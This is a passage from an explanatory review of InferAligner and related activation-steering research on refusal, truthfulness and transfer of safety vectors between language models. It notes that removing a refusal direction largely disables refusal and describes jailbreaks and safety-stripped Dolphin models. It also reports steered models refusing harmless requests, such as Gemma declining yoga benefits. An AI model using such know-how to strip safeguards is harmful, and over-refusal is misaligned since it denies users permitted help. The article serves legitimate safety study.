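# InferAligner and its place in activation steering research

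## Steering a language model through its activations

*InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a method for making a poorly aligned language model refuse harmful requests without retraining it. The method takes a vector from a second model that already refuses such requests and adds the vector to the first model's activations as that model runs, but only when the request looks harmful.

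Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on examples or human preferences, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. Activation steering changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Several research groups published versions of this idea in 2023, and InferAligner reuses many parts of their methods.

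### What an added vector does

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in early steering experiments, each list has 1,600 numbers.

Each layer computes an update and adds it to each token's list of numbers. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Because every layer works by addition, a vector that an experimenter adds halfway through stays in the total, and the later layers process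 it like any earlier layer's contribution.

This explains how the vector reaches the output, but not why the output still makes sense. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) remark in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that in most programs, adding values to loosely chosen places in memory would produce nothing sensible. They explain the difference with a hypothesis that has a good deal of support in the field. It holds that networks represent features of a text as directions in activation space, and that the direction for a given feature stays roughly the same across many inputs. Adding a vector in the direction for "love" should then produce more love-related text whatever the prompt.

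Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a steering vector produces its effect inside three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, for one behaviour, refusal. Attention determines both which earlier tokens a model draws on and what it copies from them. When the researchers kept the selection of tokens as it was without steering, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance, so the vector works mostly through what attention copies. About a tenth of the connections between the models' components were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

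Nearly all the methods that follow use one formula:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

The experimenter sets the strength of the steering by trial and error, because weak steering has no effect and very strong steering degrades the text. Methods differ in how they find the direction, where they add it, and whether they add it for every input.

The most common way to find a direction is the mean difference, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average to (5, 5). Two harmless prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average to (2, 1). The mean difference is (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmless prompt has activation (2, 0), adding this direction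 at strength 5 moves the activation to (5, 4), close to the harmful average. A model that refuses harmful prompts then becomes likely to refuse this one.

Averaging over many prompts helps because any two prompts differ in many ways besides harmfulness, and the accidental differences mostly cancel out. Systematic differences remain, so if all the harmful prompts were commands and all the harmless ones were questions, the direction would also partly encode the difference between commands and questions.

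### From one pair of prompts to an average

Activation addition, the simplest method, doesn't use averages. Turner and colleagues run the model on a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at one layer and subtract the second set from the first. They multiply the result by a chosen strength and add it at the same layer for every user prompt, starting from the first token. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. The method needs no training and takes minutes to try, but in tests on film reviews, steering the sentiment made the text 1.5 to 3 times worse on the team's fluency measure.

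A steering direction computed from one pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reported that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, so they used hundreds of pairs instead. The prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, one matching the target behaviour and the other its opposite. The team averages the differences in activations at the answer letter and adds the result at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, steering for corrigibility (accepting correction by developers) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83.

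Inference-time intervention aims more narrowly at truthfulness. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) started from a gap they measured in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, separated true answers from false ones better than the model's own answers did, by a margin of 40%. The activations therefore contained information about truth that did not reach the output.

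Each layer's attention consists of many parallel units called heads. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every head, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, while many did no better than chance. The team steered only the heads with the highest-scoring probes (48 heads in LLaMA 7B), at every token of the answer and for every question.

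The probes choose the heads, but Li and colleagues found a better steering direction in the mean difference between activations on true and on false answers. Steering along the probe's own direction raised LLaMA 7B's score from 30.5% to 34.8%, while the mean difference raised it to 42.3%, so they used the mean difference from then on. Wang and colleagues describe the method as steering along directions from the probes, which fits only the weaker variant. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with extra training to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, which matters because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful, and strong steering did produce more of those replies.

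*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave its name to the wider attempt to read and control concepts in a model through directions in its activations. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work the same way, into locating a concept and then modifying it.

Zou and colleagues locate a concept by giving the model texts or instructions that differ in it, pairing the resulting activations and subtracting one from the other in each pair. They then apply principal component analysis to these differences to find the direction along which they vary most. If the pairs differ mainly in the concept, that direction should track it. They call this direction, the first principal component, a reading vector, and between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to compute one.

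To control the model, they add the reading vector at layers where it detects the concept well. The added vector is the same for every input, which they list as a drawback. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a reading vector for honesty raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 42.4%. A variant that needs more computation, because it runs the model under two opposed instructions to compute a new vector for each input, reached 54.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' results, which come from free-form answers and a different score.

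Zou and colleagues also compared several ways of extracting a direction, which bears on InferAligner's choice of method. Their test concept was utility, roughly how good or bad a situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a trained classifier, recognised utility most accurately, but adding it barely changed the model's output. The difference between class means did best across their tests as a whole. Li and colleagues had found much the same with truthfulness. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore have little effect on behaviour, and on this evidence the mean difference is the safer choice for steering.

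### Harmfulness and refusal as directions

In an early safety experiment, Zou and colleagues extracted a harmfulness vector from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, using 64 harmful instructions and 64 benign ones. The vector separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, even though the model often complied with those prompts. So the model's compliance was not due to a failure to detect harm.

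Adding this vector to every input made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Zou and colleagues therefore chose the sign based on the input. They pushed an activation further toward the harmful side if it already leaned that way, and away from it otherwise. Against an automatically generated jailbreak, refusals of harmful requests rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of benign requests that the model followed fell from 98% to 92%. A constant push did almost as well, scoring 81% and 92% on the same test.

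Wang and colleagues describe InferAligner as the first use of activation engineering to make a model harmless at inference time. That claim is hard to reconcile with this experiment, which appeared in October 2023, three months before their preprint. They have a stronger claim to novelty for the borrowed vector and for the gate that switches steering off completely for harmless prompts.

The best-known result on refusal came later, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens between the instruction and the reply. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate vector, and they took the one that worked best on a separate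 set of prompts as the model's refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues then added the direction at its original layer, at all tokens and for every input. All 13 models began to refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They also found that removing the direction largely disables refusal, which makes it a weakness of open models as well as a way to control them. They cautioned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or something with no simple name.

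The InferAligner preprint by Wang and colleagues dates from January 2024, before the refusal-direction paper appeared in June, so it does not build on that paper. The two extract their vectors in nearly the same way, by averaging the activations at the end of harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Wang and colleagues take the last token at each layer and scale the result to length one, whereas Arditi and colleagues search for a single best vector and add it at its original length. Both teams were using an established technique, which Panickssery and colleagues had already called "Mean Difference" in December 2023.

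Later research has complicated the idea that refusal has a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate mean differences for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concern safety, such as declining to help with a crime. Others are unrelated to harm, such as declining a request that is incomplete or that the model cannot fulfill. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

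Steering along these different directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, with some vectors producing moral judgments and others terse expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject. One exception in their figures is the direction for incomplete requests, which left refusal rates in Qwen-7B almost unchanged. The study also covers only three models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

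Steering also made the model refuse benign requests. In Gemma 2 9B, strong steering along any of the 11 directions produced refusals to at least 92% of the prompts that the model should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. At lower strengths, the two rates rose together. An always-on refusal vector makes a model refuse more often without improving its judgment about when to refuse. InferAligner's gate addresses this problem.

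In all four of the main methods, the direction comes from the same model that the researchers steer.

| Method | Source of the direction | Where added | Always on? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Difference between two prompts | One layer, from the first token | Yes | Wedding-related completions: about 2% to over 90% (GPT-2-XL) |
| Inference-time intervention | Mean difference between true and false answers | Selected attention heads, every answer token | Yes | Truthful and informative score: 32.5% to 65.1% (Alpaca) |
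| Representation engineering | First principal component of paired differences | Layers that read the concept well | Yes, except that the sign followed the input in the harmfulness test | TruthfulQA multiple choice: 35.9% to 42.4% (Llama 2 13B Chat) |
| Refusal direction | Mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions | One layer, all tokens | Yes | Refusal of harmless requests in 13 chat models |

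## How InferAligner works and what its tests showed

Pengyu Wang, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues at Fudan University designed InferAligner for a common situation in open-model development. A developer fine-tunes a base model, which has learned only to continue text, for finance, medicine or mathematics without teaching it to refuse harmful requests.

The developer could add safety training, but that takes data and computing power, and it often makes the model somewhat worse at its main task, a loss known as the alignment tax. With InferAligner, the developer trains only for the task, and the vector borrowed from an aligned model makes the model refuse. The aligned model is typically the chat version that the base model's maker released alongside it.

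Wang and colleagues expected this to work because earlier research suggested that alignment training mostly changes the style of a model's answers and leaves its internal representation of concepts unchanged. If so, a fine-tuned base model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and lacks only the tendency to refuse.

### The algorithm

The preparation uses 128 prompts. Half are harmful instructions from AdvBench, a collection of 520 commands such as a request for a step-by-step guide to identity theft. The other half are harmless questions from TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues ran all 128 through the target model and recorded the activation of each prompt's last token at every layer. The safety related vector (SRV) for a layer is the mean difference between the two sets' activations at that layer, scaled to length one.

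They did the same with the aligned model, but called its vector a safety steering vector (SSV) because it has a different purpose. The target model's SRV detects harmful prompts, and the SSV changes the response to them.

Detection is the task of the guidance gate. For a new prompt with last-token activation a, and with s as the target model's SRV, the gate g at a given layer is:

g = 1 if a · s + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

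The product a · s is the prompt's projection on the SRV, or how far its activation extends in the harmful direction. The constant b is the negative of the average projection of the 128 preparation prompts, so the gate opens when a prompt's projection is above that average. Because half the preparation prompts are harmful and half are harmless, the average lies midway between the two groups' means. The gate therefore assigns each prompt to the group whose average activation is closer.

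The last step is the formula common to most steering methods, with the gate as an extra factor:

new activation = old activation + α × g × ŝ

Here ŝ is the SSV for that layer and α is the strength. The activation does not change when g is 0, and the same shift applies at every token when g is 1. Each layer has its own gate and vectors, so two layers can in principle classify the same prompt differently.

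The invented two-number activations from the mean-difference example can illustrate the steps. The harmful prompts averaged (5, 5) and the harmless ones (2, 1), which gave the direction (0.6, 0.8), used here as the target model's SRV. The harmful average projects to 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 and the harmless average to 2, so the midpoint is 4.5 and b is −4.5. A user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's house, and the prompt's last token has activation (6, 3). Its projection is 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6. Adding b gives 1.5, which is positive, so the gate opens. If the aligned model's SSV is (0.8, 0.6), a strength of 4 adds (3.2, 2.4) and the activation becomes (9.2, 5.4). Another user asks for the area of a triangle, and the last token has activation (3, 1). This projects to 2.6, below 4.5, so the gate stays closed and the model answers as it would without InferAligner.

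Wang and colleagues steered layers 12 to 23 of the models with 7 billion parameters and layers 16 to 31 of those with 13 billion. They picked these ranges by rule of thumb, as layers where both models accurately separated harmful from harmless prompts. The steering strength was 4 for every model except those based on InternLM, an open Chinese model family, which needed 8. In their January 2024 preprint, they attribute the higher value to InternLM's chat version, whose safety training they call relatively poor.

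The researchers chose the steering strength differently in the two versions of the paper. For the preprint, they tried values on about 40 instructions from the harmful test set, so the reported results include instructions used to tune the method. For the version published in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, they instead compared six values from 1 to 8 on the 128 preparation prompts. Both procedures led to strengths of 4 and 8, which suggests that the overlap between tuning and test data in the preprint had little influence on the results.

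### Results on fine-tuned models

The main experiment used Llama 2 7B as the base model and its chat version as the aligned model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the base model, one each for finance, medicine and mathematics, and mixed general conversations into the training data so that the models could still hold a dialogue.

The InferAligner paper measured safety with two sets of prompts. One held the 456 AdvBench instructions left over from the preparation. The other combined 50 of these with ten jailbreak templates, including role play and computer-generated suffixes, to make 500 prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was harmful. The paper measured usefulness by accuracy on standard tests in each field, such as medical exam questions and math word problems.

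The comparison included two kinds of alternative. Some change the weights:

- adding 100 safe responses to harmful requests to the fine-tuning data;
- fine-tuning the chat model instead of the base model;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, applied after the fine-tuning.

The others only add text to the prompt. Self-Reminder surrounds the user's request with text discouraging harmful content, and Goal Priority adds an instruction to put harmlessness before helpfulness.

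The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Each cell below gives three percentages, for the finance, medicine and mathematics models in that order.

| Model | ASR, direct requests | ASR, jailbreaks | Accuracy on the field's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned base model, no safety measure | 38.4 / 31.6 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 21.4 / 42.2 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |
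| With 100 safe examples in training | 0.7 / 0.0 / 0.2 | 13.4 / 0.6 / 14.0 | 92.9 / 40.1 / 36.7 |
| Fine-tuned chat model | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.4 / 2.6 | 93.7 / 40.6 / 36.8 |
| With DPO | 0.0 / 4.6 / 3.7 | 1.0 / 20.4 / 11.6 | 93.0 / 41.6 / 26.8 |
| With Self-Reminder | 25.0 / 29.2 / 14.9 | 34.8 / 25.8 / 37.2 | 92.8 / 43.4 / 38.0 |
| With Goal Priority | 21.3 / 11.0 / 7.5 | 25.8 / 13.6 / 4.2 | 92.4 / 43.8 / 39.3 |
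| With InferAligner | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |

In mathematics, InferAligner reduced the ASR from 36.8% to zero on direct requests and from 42.2% to zero on jailbreaks, while accuracy stayed at 39.0%. With DPO, the ASR was 3.7% on direct requests and 11.6% on jailbreaks, and accuracy fell to 26.8%. InferAligner performed similarly in finance and medicine, with one harmful answer among the 500 finance jailbreaks. DPO also did well in finance, so its poor results elsewhere may be partly due to how Wang and colleagues trained it. They used a general dataset of dialogue preferences, and adding mathematics problems might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

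The unprotected models gave harmful answers to only about a third of the direct requests, which is low for models without safety training. The general conversations in the fine-tuning data may have taught them some caution, since several of their published answers open with disclaimers typical of chat assistants. Jailbreaks also had less resistance to overcome than in a chat model, and on the medical model they succeeded less often than direct requests.

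Wang and colleagues repeated the test with models built on Llama 3, Qwen and InternLM, taking the vector from each family's own chat version. ASR again dropped sharply while task performance stayed steady. In the EMNLP version, Llama 3 replaced the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 included in the preprint.

The InferAligner paper also tests the method on LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text and whose language component is derived from Llama 2. For this test, the paper introduces MM-Harmful Bench, a set of 100 harmful requests that make sense only with the accompanying picture and cover ten kinds of malicious intent, such as theft, fraud and self-harm. Both the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA refused all 100 requests when steered with a vector from Llama 2's chat version, which has never processed an image. The vector added almost no running time, whereas Goal Priority's long instructions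 slowed the model considerably.

MM-Harmful Bench contains no harmless requests, and Wang and colleagues report only safety and speed for LLaVA, so a model that refused every question about every picture would have scored just as well. One of their published examples suggests that this is a real concern. The user asks how to teach young children to use the objects in a picture, apparently a gun. LLaVA with InferAligner declines to help with "teaching young children to use objects in pictures" and calls that unethical. The paper presents such answers as identifying what is harmful in the request, but this one never names the object, and its objection would apply equally to a picture of crayons.

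### How strong the evidence is

The large fall in ASR is convincing for the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, but a developer may not need InferAligner to achieve it. Fine-tuning the chat model instead of the base model brought ASR below 1% on direct requests and to between 1.0% and 2.6% on jailbreaks. In its usual form, InferAligner takes its vector from that same chat model, so a developer who can use the method could usually have fine-tuned the chat model instead.

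The remaining argument for InferAligner is accuracy. The fine-tuned chat model scored about two points lower than the fine-tuned base model in medicine and mathematics, but almost one point higher in finance. These differences are weak evidence of an alignment tax because they are small and come from single scores, without margins of error, for separately trained models. InferAligner has a clearer advantage when someone has already fine-tuned a base model and doesn't want to repeat the work.

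#### Requests that only sound dangerous

InferAligner preserves a model's accuracy on financial news, patient histories and word problems. The tests contain hardly any innocent requests that sound alarming, so they don't show how it handles them. According to the preprint, the prompt-based methods also did no damage because the tasks are "clearly harmless" and so do not provoke mistaken refusals. The EMNLP version omits this remark.

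XSTest is a standard test for the problem. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes it as pairing safe prompts that contain sensitive words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, with unsafe prompts. A model should answer the safe prompts and refuse the unsafe ones. InferAligner's evaluation includes no test of this kind.

The omission matters because safety scores and mistaken refusals can rise together, so a safety test alone can make a change look better than it is. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a later method for transferring alignment while a model runs, reports both. Removing one of its components, a judge meant to prevent needless refusals, improved its result on AdvBench by 3.5 percentage points but raised mistaken refusals on XSTest by 6.4 points.

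Steering can also make a model follow fewer harmless requests. In the harmfulness experiment by Zou and colleagues, where the steering direction depended on the input, half of the 500 test instructions were harmless. With no jailbreak attached, steering reduced the share of harmless instructions that Vicuna-13B followed from 94% to 88%. InferAligner should do better on harmless prompts that its gate classifies correctly, since it doesn't steer the model on those, but the size of the improvement depends on how often the gate is right outside its own test set.

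#### What the gate detects

Wang and colleagues tested the gate at layer 12 of the mathematics model, extracting the vector by mean difference and by two other methods, one from Zou and colleagues and one from Panickssery and colleagues. The gate was 100% accurate on that test set with all three methods, and the vectors were more than 99.8% similar to one another. Wang and colleagues kept the mean difference because it is the simplest to compute.

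Every method scored perfectly, which suggests that the test was easy, possibly because of the prompts. AdvBench consists of commands and TruthfulQA consists of questions, so the mean difference between the two sets captures grammatical form as well as harm. A gate could therefore score 100% while relying partly on whether a prompt is a command or a question. This is an inference from the datasets, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

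The unchanged task accuracy is some evidence against this explanation, because it implies that the gate stayed closed on thousands of words of medical and financial text unlike anything in TruthfulQA. But exam questions and word problems usually end in a question too. Harmless commands, such as "write a cover letter", or harmful requests phrased as questions would be a better check.

The jailbreak results raise a similar doubt. The near-zero ASR implies that the gate opened for almost all of the 500 prompts, even though the templates surround the harmful request with other text. The gate may have detected the request or reacted to the template's unusual wording. Putting harmless requests into the same ten templates would have distinguished between these explanations.

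#### What the steering adds

The preprint describes a simpler variant that returns a fixed refusal message when the gate opens, with no steering and no aligned model. Wang and colleagues offer it for cases where no aligned model exists. They report an effect "similar to that of InferAligner" but give no figures. This comparison bears directly on how much the borrowed vector adds. The EMNLP version omits the variant.

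If the gate catches nearly every harmful prompt in the test, a fixed refusal will bring the ASR near zero because the model never answers those prompts. Most of the measured safety therefore comes from detecting harmful prompts, which requires only the target model's own activations. The SSV affects the response the user reads after detection. Wang and colleagues prefer the full method because the steered model explains its refusal. In one example, the model based on InternLM declined to explain insider trading, then described how a company can prevent it.

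Steering might have a second benefit that the InferAligner paper did not test. If the gate opens by mistake on a harmless request, a steered model could still recognise the request as harmless and answer it, whereas a fixed refusal would always leave it unanswered. The refusal-direction experiments by Arditi and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since adding their vector made chat models refuse plainly harmless requests. Comparing the two variants on XSTest would show how much the borrowed vector helps in practice.

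#### The judge's treatment of nonsense

GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with human labels on 98.2% of 120 sample answers, compared with 60.8% for a search for stock refusal phrases. But it was instructed to label gibberish and mere repetition of the prompt as safe. Wang and colleagues chose it over GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 tended to mark nonsense as harmful. Strong steering can degrade text, so under this rule a vector that made the model produce gibberish would also lower its ASR.

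InferAligner also reports a safety score from 1 to 5, which largely answers the objection for the paper's main setting. Vague answers score in the middle and clear refusals at the top. As the strength rose to 4, the average came close to 5, a score that incoherent text should not get. The published examples are also readable refusals. However, the score covers only responses to harmful instructions, so it doesn't measure text quality when the gate opens on a harmless one.

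### Whether InferAligner was first

In the EMNLP version, Wang and colleagues still claim to be the first to use activation engineering for harmlessness, despite the earlier Vicuna experiment by Zou and colleagues. The conditional rule in that experiment even resembles the gate. With a as the activation and v as the harmfulness vector, it is:

new activation = old activation + sign(a · v) × v

Both rules use a projection to decide what to do with an input. Zou and colleagues' rule always applies a push, whose direction depends on whether the projection is above or below zero. InferAligner does nothing if the projection is below a threshold, which is the average projection of the preparation prompts. Wang and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues' work as a way to extract concepts such as honesty, but do not mention its experiment on harmful instructions.

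Contrastive activation addition, by Panickssery and colleagues, is a weaker precedent for InferAligner than its use of the word "refusal" suggests. In the December 2023 version of the paper, "refusal" steering meant getting Llama 2 to reject questions with false premises, such as one about an invented event, to reduce hallucination. A later revision added a vector for refusal in the usual sense, but that revision cites a web page accessed in February 2024, so it came after the InferAligner preprint. The vector also had little effect on open-ended answers, where GPT-4 gave Llama 2 7B Chat an average refusal rating of 4.62 both with and without it.

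## When a safety direction works in another model

InferAligner takes its steering vector from an aligned model, even though the target model has its own safety related vector (SRV). The target's SRV detects harmful prompts well enough to operate the gate. If it could also steer the target, a developer would not need the aligned model.

### Where the vector comes from

Wang and colleagues tried this by using the target's own SRV in place of the aligned model's vector. In the January 2024 preprint, they report that adding the target's own vector does not seem to reduce ASR effectively, but in the EMNLP version they write that it "seems to worsen" safety. They plot the results in both versions without giving exact figures.

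The preprint also reports that subtracting the target's own vector lowered ASR, but the answers scored only about 2.5 to 3.5 on the five-point safety scale. ASR fell because the answers were unclear in intent and sometimes irrelevant to the question, rather than because the model refused.

As intended, adding the vector from Llama 2's chat version produced clear refusals, and subtracting it made the answers more harmful. Wang and colleagues scale every vector to length one, so the target model's own vector also works as a rough control, showing that the effect depends on the vector's direction and not only its size. They did not test random directions, which would have been a stronger check.

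For the EMNLP version, Wang and colleagues also took a vector from SafeLIMA, a much simpler aligned model that they trained on 1,000 general instructions from the LIMA dataset and 100 examples of safe responses. Llama 2's chat version, by contrast, went through several rounds of fine-tuning and training on human feedback. SafeLIMA's vector still made the target model refuse, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a higher steering strength can make up for a weaker vector. A developer without a suitable chat model could therefore train a model like SafeLIMA once and, in principle, reuse its vector for every model fine-tuned from the same base.

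### Recognising harm and refusing

These results probably arise because a model can recognise harm without tending to refuse. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one that rises with the harmfulness of the request and one that rises with the model's tendency to refuse. An aligned model might average (5, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so its mean difference, (4, 4), contains both recognition and refusal. A model without safety training might average (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, for a mean difference of (4, 0). This vector detects harm well, but adding it only raises the harmfulness number, which does not lead this model to refuse.

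Steering leaves the target model's weights unchanged, so when the borrowed vector leads to a coherent refusal, the target's own later layers have produced that refusal from the vector. The target can refuse when steered, but it lacks a reliable connection between recognising harm and refusing. Wang and colleagues are therefore probably putting it too strongly when they speculate, in the EMNLP version, that their fine-tuned models "lack the capability to refuse" harmful requests. They came closer in the preprint, where they speculated that unaligned models may already be able to recognise and refuse harmful requests but fail to use these abilities effectively.

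Other research supports the distinction. Zou and colleagues found that Vicuna often complied with jailbreaks it had recognised as harmful. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) cites Zheng and colleagues (2024) as showing that models represent harmfulness independently of whether they refuse.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also ran an experiment close to InferAligner's own-vector test. They worked with the Dolphin models, which their developers fine-tuned to ignore safety restrictions. The method, rank-one safety injection, takes a mean difference from a model and builds it permanently into that model's weights. For each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the change is:

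new W = W + α × ŝ × w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the model's own safety direction scaled to length one, w̄ is the average of the matrix's rows, and α is the strength. For an input x, the edit shifts the matrix's output along ŝ by α × (w̄ · x). It therefore acts like steering whose size depends on the input, but it has no gate, so it applies to every prompt.

The researchers computed each model's safety direction twice, once from plain prompts and once from prompts preceded by a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling the model to reject harmful requests. They removed the system prompt before testing the edited models. The table shows the share of 550 harmful requests that each model handled safely.

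| Dolphin 3.0 model | Unedited | Direction from plain prompts | Direction from prompts with refusal instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 18.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 33.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 88.9% | 100.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 47.8% | 92.0% |

Strengthening the direction extracted from plain prompts made three of the four models less safe, much as Wang and colleagues found. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the 8B model was the exception because its fine-tuning had not completely erased the original safety training. A direction extracted from the model itself while it was refusing improved safety in all four.

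The experiment does not cleanly separate recognizing harm from refusing. In the 3B Qwen model, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped considerably without the system prompt, so the plain direction may have failed partly because it detected harm poorly. InferAligner's target models, by contrast, separated the two kinds of prompt well.

The results suggest an alternative to taking a vector from another model. A developer could instruct the target model to refuse harmful requests, extract a direction while it follows that instruction, then remove the instruction and steer with that direction. InferAligner's target models respond to such instructions, since the Self-Reminder prompt lowered ASR on direct requests. Wang and colleagues did not try this method.

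### Models built from the same base

A vector from Llama 2's chat version can work unchanged in a model fine-tuned from Llama 2's base because both models started from the same weights. Fine-tuning usually changes those weights only modestly, so many directions keep their meaning, though which ones do depends on what the later training changed.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the open dataset Tulu 3, and Meta's chat model, Instruct, which also went through preference training. SFT teaches a model to imitate example answers. The researchers computed a refusal direction in each model using Arditi and colleagues' method, then added the directions while the models answered 100 harmless prompts. The table shows how often the models refused.

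| Model steered | No steering | Its own direction | SFT model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | not tested | own direction |
| SFT | 1% | 100% | own direction | 85% |
| Instruct | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

The base model's direction had little effect on Instruct. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B, where the base direction produced 9% refusals and the chat model's own direction produced 75%. In the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the figures were 27% and 68%. The SFT model was an exception, because the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts. Du and colleagues suggest that this model is more inclined to refuse in general and that preference training may have reduced that inclination in Instruct.

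The 98% result is the most encouraging one for InferAligner because different developers trained the SFT model and Instruct separately from the same base. It shows that a refusal direction can work across two such models, at least when both already refuse.

Truthfulness directions transferred well in the same models. Du and colleagues measured how far a direction moved a model's judgment of a statement between true and false, with a score of 1 for a complete reversal. On statements about cities, Instruct scored 0.88 with its own direction and 0.90 with the base model's. Across six datasets, the two scores never differed by more than 0.04. Training after the base stage therefore largely preserved how the model represents truth but changed how it represents refusal. A general mismatch between the two models' activations does not explain why refusal transferred poorly from base to Instruct.

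InferAligner needs the opposite transfer, from an aligned model to one built on a base model. Du and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier experiments in which a chat model's refusal direction also worked in its base model. This asymmetry fits the two-number example, in which only the aligned model's vector includes a push towards refusal.

However, steering the base model with its own direction made it refuse 59% of harmless prompts, which seems to conflict with InferAligner's own-vector result. Llama 3.1's base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, so its mean difference could partly reflect refusal. Du and colleagues also searched for the most effective layer and token position, while Wang and colleagues always used the last token and a preset range of layers. InferAligner's result may depend on the models and the extraction procedure, and it does not show that an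 unaligned model's own vector never works.

### Unlike models need a map

Copying a vector directly does not work between models from different families. Their activations may have different lengths, which would make the addition impossible. Even when the lengths match, numbers at the same position in the two models' activations have no particular relation to each other, because each model learned its own coordinates.

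A cross-model map converts one model's activations into another's. To build one, a researcher runs the same prompts through both models and records a pair of activations for each prompt. The researcher then uses regression to find the matrix and constant offset that best predict the target model's activations from those of the source model, which supplies the direction. To convert the direction, the researcher passes the source model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts through the map and subtracts one result from the other.

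Suppose activations have two numbers in the source model and three in the target model, and the fitted map turns (x, y) into (2y + 1, x, x − y). A harmful average of (5, 5) becomes (11, 5, 0), and a harmless average of (2, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The difference, (8, 3, −1), is the direction to add in the target model. The constant 1 cancels in the subtraction, so only the map's matrix affects the result.

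*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such maps to exist. It proposes that models trained on similar data learn the same underlying features, and that each model stores a different linear projection of a shared, larger space. If both models use the same features at the same strengths, a linear map can undo the source model's projection and apply the target's. The map can only be approximate when the source's smaller space omits something the target represents. Bello and colleagues nevertheless found that fitted maps could carry steering vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family. One transferred vector made Gemma 9B write about dogs.

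The broadest test for refusal comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They studied 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target. Their refusal results cover ten targets and 100 pairs. They measured how often harmless prompts met with refusal and compared the carried direction with the target's own:

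recovery = (refusal with carried direction − refusal without steering) / (refusal with own direction − refusal without steering)

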